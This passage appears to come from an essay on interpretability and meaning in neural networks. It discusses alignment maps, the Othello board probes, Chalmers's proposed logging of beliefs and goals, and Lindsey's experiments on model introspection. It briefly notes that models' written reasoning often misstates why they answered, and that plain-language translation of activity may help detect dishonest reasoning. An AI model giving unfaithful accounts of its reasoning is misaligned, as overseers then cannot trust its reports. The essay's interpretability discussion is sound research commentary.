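Roughly, the second condition means that a layer's activity identifies the input, so a map can recover from it anything the algorithm would compute from that input. The third means that for any answer a swap requires, some activity would make the network give it. A sufficiently complicated map can then match the network to the algorithm, like an enormous lookup table. This match is as trivial as the wall's match with WordStar, even though it passes a test that involves changing the system's states.

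The proof shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. They trained complicated maps on Pythia models and reached 100% accuracy on the task with names, even when the models were untrained. The proof doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model can't do the task and so fails the fifth condition. A model with 410 million adjustable numbers began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but their most complicated map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before the first step. Since an untrained network can't work out who gives the mango to whom, the map must have supplied the solution.

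However, when Sutter and colleagues tested one of the maps on names it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was low. In a different task, they also failed to find a good map for one of the algorithms, although their theorem implied that something close to one should exist.

### Why a simple map explains more

The natural response is to allow only linear maps. In the model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the map reflected what the network was doing. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but admitted they couldn't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have been doing some of the task itself.

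Geiger and colleagues are willing to count even contrived matches as implementations, but they think there is a reason to restrict the maps: people usually want to predict a model's answers to new inputs, not only explain the answers they have already seen. A map that has only memorised sentences about Juana and Kristi doesn't help predict what the model will do with other names. Suppose a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and researchers find a state that seems to record whether the price is above the lower one. If it does record this, it should do so for prices in Turkish lira as well as dollars. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which states found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on variations of this kind.

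This is a better argument than an appeal to simplicity, and it doesn't require every map to be linear. Some small networks that learn to repeat sequences of symbols use the direction of the activity to store a symbol and the size of the activity to store the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear map would miss this. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but what counts as a reasonable map may differ between kinds of system.

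Kripke's puzzle about addition arises here in practice. Suppose a network that compares two shapes is right about every pair except one, which it classifies as the same although the shapes differ. We could say that it is checking for sameness and misrepresents that pair, or that it is flawlessly computing a slightly different function, which has an exception for that pair. The second description fits its behaviour better, but Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons why the first might still explain more. It is simpler, and the rest of the system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. The first reason is close to Lewis's appeal to naturalness, and the second to teleosemantics.

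They also simplify the problem by assuming the inputs and outputs already have content. If the inputs represent faces and the output represents "same" or "different", the state in between can represent that two faces have the same expression. If the inputs represented coins instead, the same state would be about coins. A good alignment map can show which algorithm a network runs, but not what the algorithm is about.

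### A board inside the network

The best-known positive evidence comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white tiles on a 64-square board. A player captures the other's tiles by trapping them in a line between two of their own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves of Othello games and were able to read the state of the board from its activity. They used *probes*, small programs that learn to read one fact from a network's activity, such as whether there is a black tile on e4.

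A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the network's inner states. Chalmers describes how they replaced the activity that stood for a black tile on e4 with the activity for a white one. The network's moves then suited a board with a white tile there. If Black has a tile on e5 and e3 is empty, for example, Black can trap a white tile on e4 by playing on e3, but has nothing to trap there if e4 is black. Someone who changes only the inner state for e4 can therefore predict which moves should become available.

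This is much better evidence than a high score for a label. The state depends on the earlier moves and affects the later ones in the way a record of the board should. The team's first probes were non-linear, so they might have computed the board themselves rather than read it from the network, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later read the board with linear probes. It would be unreasonable to describe the network as only memorising which moves tend to follow which. Coelho Mollo and Millière had good reason to rely on models of this kind when they argued that learning to predict can be enough for a state to be about something.

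The intervention doesn't settle which board, or which square, the state is about. Othello opens with four tiles in the middle, and rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the same colours on the same squares. So if we read every "e4" as d5, every "e3" as d6, and so on for the other squares, every legal game remains legal. We can reread the inner states in the same way. The state that the team changed is then about d5, and the change still has the effect it should have. No experiment inside the network can favour one reading over the other.

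The origin of the game records might favour one interpretation. If people used "e4" for a particular square when they wrote down their games, the network's state has a causal connection to that square and not to the one opposite. But a program could have generated the same games without any physical board, and the network would be the same. In that case, its state would at most be about a position in an abstract game. Finding what the state refers to therefore requires looking outside the network, because the intervention establishes only what the state does inside it.

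### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers thinks that understanding an AI system requires knowing its *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Labels for concepts aren't enough, because a system in which "flood" and "city" are active may expect a flood in the city, want one or be trying to prevent one. He proposes *thought logging*, in which a program would take a full description of the system's workings, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and keep a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

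Existing methods supply parts of such a log. In 2024, Feng and colleagues built probes that identify names and countries in a model's activity, and another probe that matches each name to its country. Together, these can produce entries such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every sentence. Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for, but most of what they find seems to be concepts. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, but these sentences are often wrong about why the model gave its answer.

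A model's goals are harder to probe for than its beliefs. Researchers train a probe for "Greg lives in Italy" on examples in which they know whether he does, but they have no independent list of right answers for a model's goals. A complete log of a model's attitudes may also be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or windy, and so on without end. Chalmers would settle for logging the most important attitudes, or those active at the time.

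A program that keeps the log also needs a theory of content, an account of which physical or computational facts make it true that a system believes one thing and not another. Chalmers thinks that most such theories rely on two principles: information, on which a state represents what it reliably goes with, and use, on which what a state represents depends on its role in the system's later processing and behaviour. Labels for sparse features rest mainly on information, because they describe what activates the features. Amplifying the bridge feature adds evidence about use, as changing a tile did in the Othello network. Information works well for perception but less well for ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several candidates for what a state represents. Chalmers therefore expects a good theory to combine the two, though he concedes that nobody has a complete one.

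He also accepts that what a system's states are about may depend on its surroundings, as Putnam argued the meaning of "elm" does. Producing the log would then require facts about the world outside the computer, unless its entries were less specific, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

Chalmers doesn't assume that such a system has a mind. He points out that in some sense even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and the log could use a notion of belief and goal broad enough to cover thermostats. That makes the project easier to begin, and the log could be very useful for predicting what a system will do next. But even a complete and accurate log of this kind wouldn't answer Harnad's question, since every entry could be correct for a system that feels nothing. Chalmers treats logging conscious states as a separate and harder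 task, which would need a scientific theory of consciousness.

### Models that report on their own states

In all these methods, something outside the network reads its states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can report their own states. He first needed a state whose label he knew. For "bread", he could record a model's activity on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activity on similar requests about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might plant a thought this way, and he asked whether it noticed one.

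An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a planted thought before the concept's name appeared in the answer, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer from its own text that a thought had been planted. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models in the study, passed in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a planted thought.

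Lindsey also checked that planting concepts didn't just make the model more likely to answer yes. The model still answered no to unrelated questions when that was the right answer. Many of the failures were odd. For example, with "ocean" planted, the model once denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in the model's side of a conversation, then asked the model about it. The model normally called it an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answer drew on a record of its earlier state, not only on the text.

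Lindsey cautions that the models usually failed, that the set-up was artificial, and that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised. The models also described their planted thoughts in vivid terms, for example as a light coming on in a dark room, but he had no way to check those details. He doesn't claim that the models have experiences.

A system that can read its own states plausibly needs no outside interpreter for one part of what it reports. When the model says it has detected a planted thought, its answer depends on the inner state through the model's own workings, regardless of who reads it. This gives the model a direct connection to what the answer is about, which it doesn't have with uranium or bread. It is unclear whether that connection is reliable enough to count as grounding, since the model succeeds one time in five.

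However, the model's report is connected only to its internal state. Lindsey labelled the state "bread" because he had produced it with the word "bread", and the model's report matches that label, which links the state to a word. Someone learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary could number every entry and learn to turn the numbers into words very quickly without finding out what any of the words meant. For the state to be about bread, it needs some further connection to bread, such as a history of selection or a body that can find some.

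Nor could self-reading be where meaning comes from in the first place, because the regress of interpreters would start again inside the machine.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activity into ordinary text, using a method it calls natural language autoencoders. The company says its techniques for understanding models in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. A whole sentence can record what a one-word label leaves out, such as whether the model expects a flood or wants one, but it is also easier to believe. A language model's sentences usually make sense whether or not they describe the activity correctly, so making sense is hardly evidence that a translation is right. The comparison that Heap and colleagues made for labels would be a useful check here too. If translations of a random network's activity read just as well, their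 fluency comes from the translator.
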